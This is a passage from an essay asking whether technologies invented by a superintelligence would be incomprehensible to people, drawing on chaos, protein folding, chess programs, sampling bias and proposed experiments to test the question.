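Wolfram's experience gives some reason to doubt the comparison. He says that most advanced abstractions no longer feel fundamentally different once he understands them, and that people usually have to get used to one level before they can learn the next. This suggests that people could learn much more with patient teaching. Wolfram suspects that reaching a new pocket sometimes takes only education and sometimes a more capable brain, but he does not estimate how often each is true. The existence of infinitely many pockets also does not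 show that many of them are useful. We could invent a word for every pattern of clouds, for example, but few of the words would help anyone build anything.

### What no mind could forecast

Chaos is a separate limit on what a superintelligence could find. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so forecasts fail even with perfect knowledge of the laws and a fast enough computer. AI Impacts gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

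Better measurements extend predictions only a little. In an idealised game of billiards, an error in the angle of a ball might grow tenfold at each collision. If the first shot is off by one part in a million, the ball's direction is unpredictable after six collisions. Aiming a thousand times more accurately adds only three collisions to that number. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that the gravity of people standing near the table would make ideal balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

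No mind could therefore design a device that relied on the exact outcome of a long chain of unstable events. But a superintelligence might predict averages better than we can, and it could often do without a forecast by measuring what happens and correcting for it, as a cyclist does.

Technologies are by definition repeatable, so they must either resist small disturbances or correct for them. People can therefore say of every technology that doing one thing reliably produces another. But this may be no more informative than knowing that ether makes patients unconscious, so people may still be unable to understand why a technology works.

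Chaos and irreducibility would also slow a superintelligence down. *The Structure of Opacity* argues that a drug's effect depends on the whole body over a long time, so even someone who knew every molecular rule would often have to run a trial and wait. A superintelligence might need 20 years to show that a treatment for ageing has no harmful effects after 20 years. Shortcuts may exist for some drugs, but often the only way to learn whether one exists is to look for it.

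### Intuition or exhaustive search

David Manheim distinguishes two kinds of practical problem and asks which is more common. Some can be solved with better intuition than humans have, as when AlphaGo chose move 37 in Go. Others can be solved only by checking every possibility, as computers did with long chess endgames. If most practical problems are of the first kind, a superintelligence could do many things that people cannot understand. If most are of the second kind, intelligence would not help much, because there are far too many possible viruses or microscopic machines to search.

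Practical problems may rarely need exhaustive search, because people can usually accept a solution that is nearly the best. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips through 20 cities, but a driver with a map can plan a reasonably short one in a few minutes. Accepting such solutions makes the search easier for a superintelligence, but also for us.

Predicting a protein's shape is a clear example of a practical problem that intuition beyond ours can help solve. If each of the 100 units in a small protein could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. AlphaFold usually predicts the right one without trying them all, and no biologist can match it by eye. It can do this only because it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured. A superintelligence might need as much data to develop similar intuitions about other subjects.

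Chess is an example that depends less on nature. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a program that DeepMind trained to imitate the judgements of a strong conventional engine. The program chooses moves without looking ahead. It reached grandmaster level at fast chess but remained weaker than the engine. The paper takes this gap as evidence that chess has no compact shortcut. But the program's 270 million adjustable numbers replaced a great deal of search, and a computer can easily store that many, although they are far too many for a person to learn. We would expect to find something like this between the two bounds, although, like the longest endgame wins, it is at most out of reach in practice.

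The answer to Manheim's question probably varies by field. AlphaFold and the chess program suggest that the first kind of problem is fairly common, at least where a machine can learn from a great many examples. They don't show how often what the machine has learned includes a principle that people could learn separately.

### Why human technology is a biased sample

People understand most of the technologies they have invented, at least collectively. This is weak evidence that most possible technologies are understandable, because humans would mainly have invented the ones they could understand, whatever the others were like. Similarly, the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

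Simon wrote that complex systems in nature that are not made of parts within parts might largely "escape our observation and our understanding". He left open whether people understand the world because it is organised as parts within parts, or whether it looks that way because they fail to notice the rest. His watchmakers example gives some support to the first answer, because it shows why systems made of parts within parts would be common whether or not anyone observed them.

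A fairer sample would contain things that were found without anyone needing to understand them. It would include living cells, drugs that chemists discovered by screening thousands of compounds, evolved circuits, and the detectors that Krenn and his colleagues designed by computer. People have explained some of these well, some partly and some hardly at all, a much weaker record than that of ordinary engineering. But this sample has biases of its own. Researchers choose the problems and often the building blocks, and they are more likely to publish an explanation than a failure to find one.

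### What would shift the estimate

Researchers could get a better estimate by choosing machine-made designs at random before anyone had tried to explain them. Suppose they gave each of 200 designs to a different team, which would study it for a year with AI tutors and then have to predict the effects of changes to it. If all 200 teams succeeded, we could be fairly confident that such teams would fail on no more than about 1.5 per cent of designs like these. Repeating the experiment with designs from stronger AI systems would be even more informative. If the teams' success rate fell steadily as the systems improved, incomprehensible technologies would probably be common among a superintelligence's inventions.

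It would also help to know how much performance people lose by insisting on designs they can understand. The simplified neutron-star detector that Krenn and his colleagues explained was half as sensitive as the original. If engineers usually lost only a few per cent, they would have little reason to want incomprehensible technologies, even if there were many. If the best understandable drug usually worked only a hundredth as well as the best drug, people would have a strong reason to use drugs they did not understand.

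Some tests are already under way. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. If mathematicians can teach the proof to graduate students ten years from now, that will be some evidence that results a machine finds in an unreadable form often have a readable one. A complete explanation of how the bacterium with 473 genes works would be stronger evidence, because neither a human nor an AI trained on human work designed its genes. If in 2060 biologists with much better tools still could not say what some of those genes do, the case for machinery beyond human understanding would be considerably stronger.
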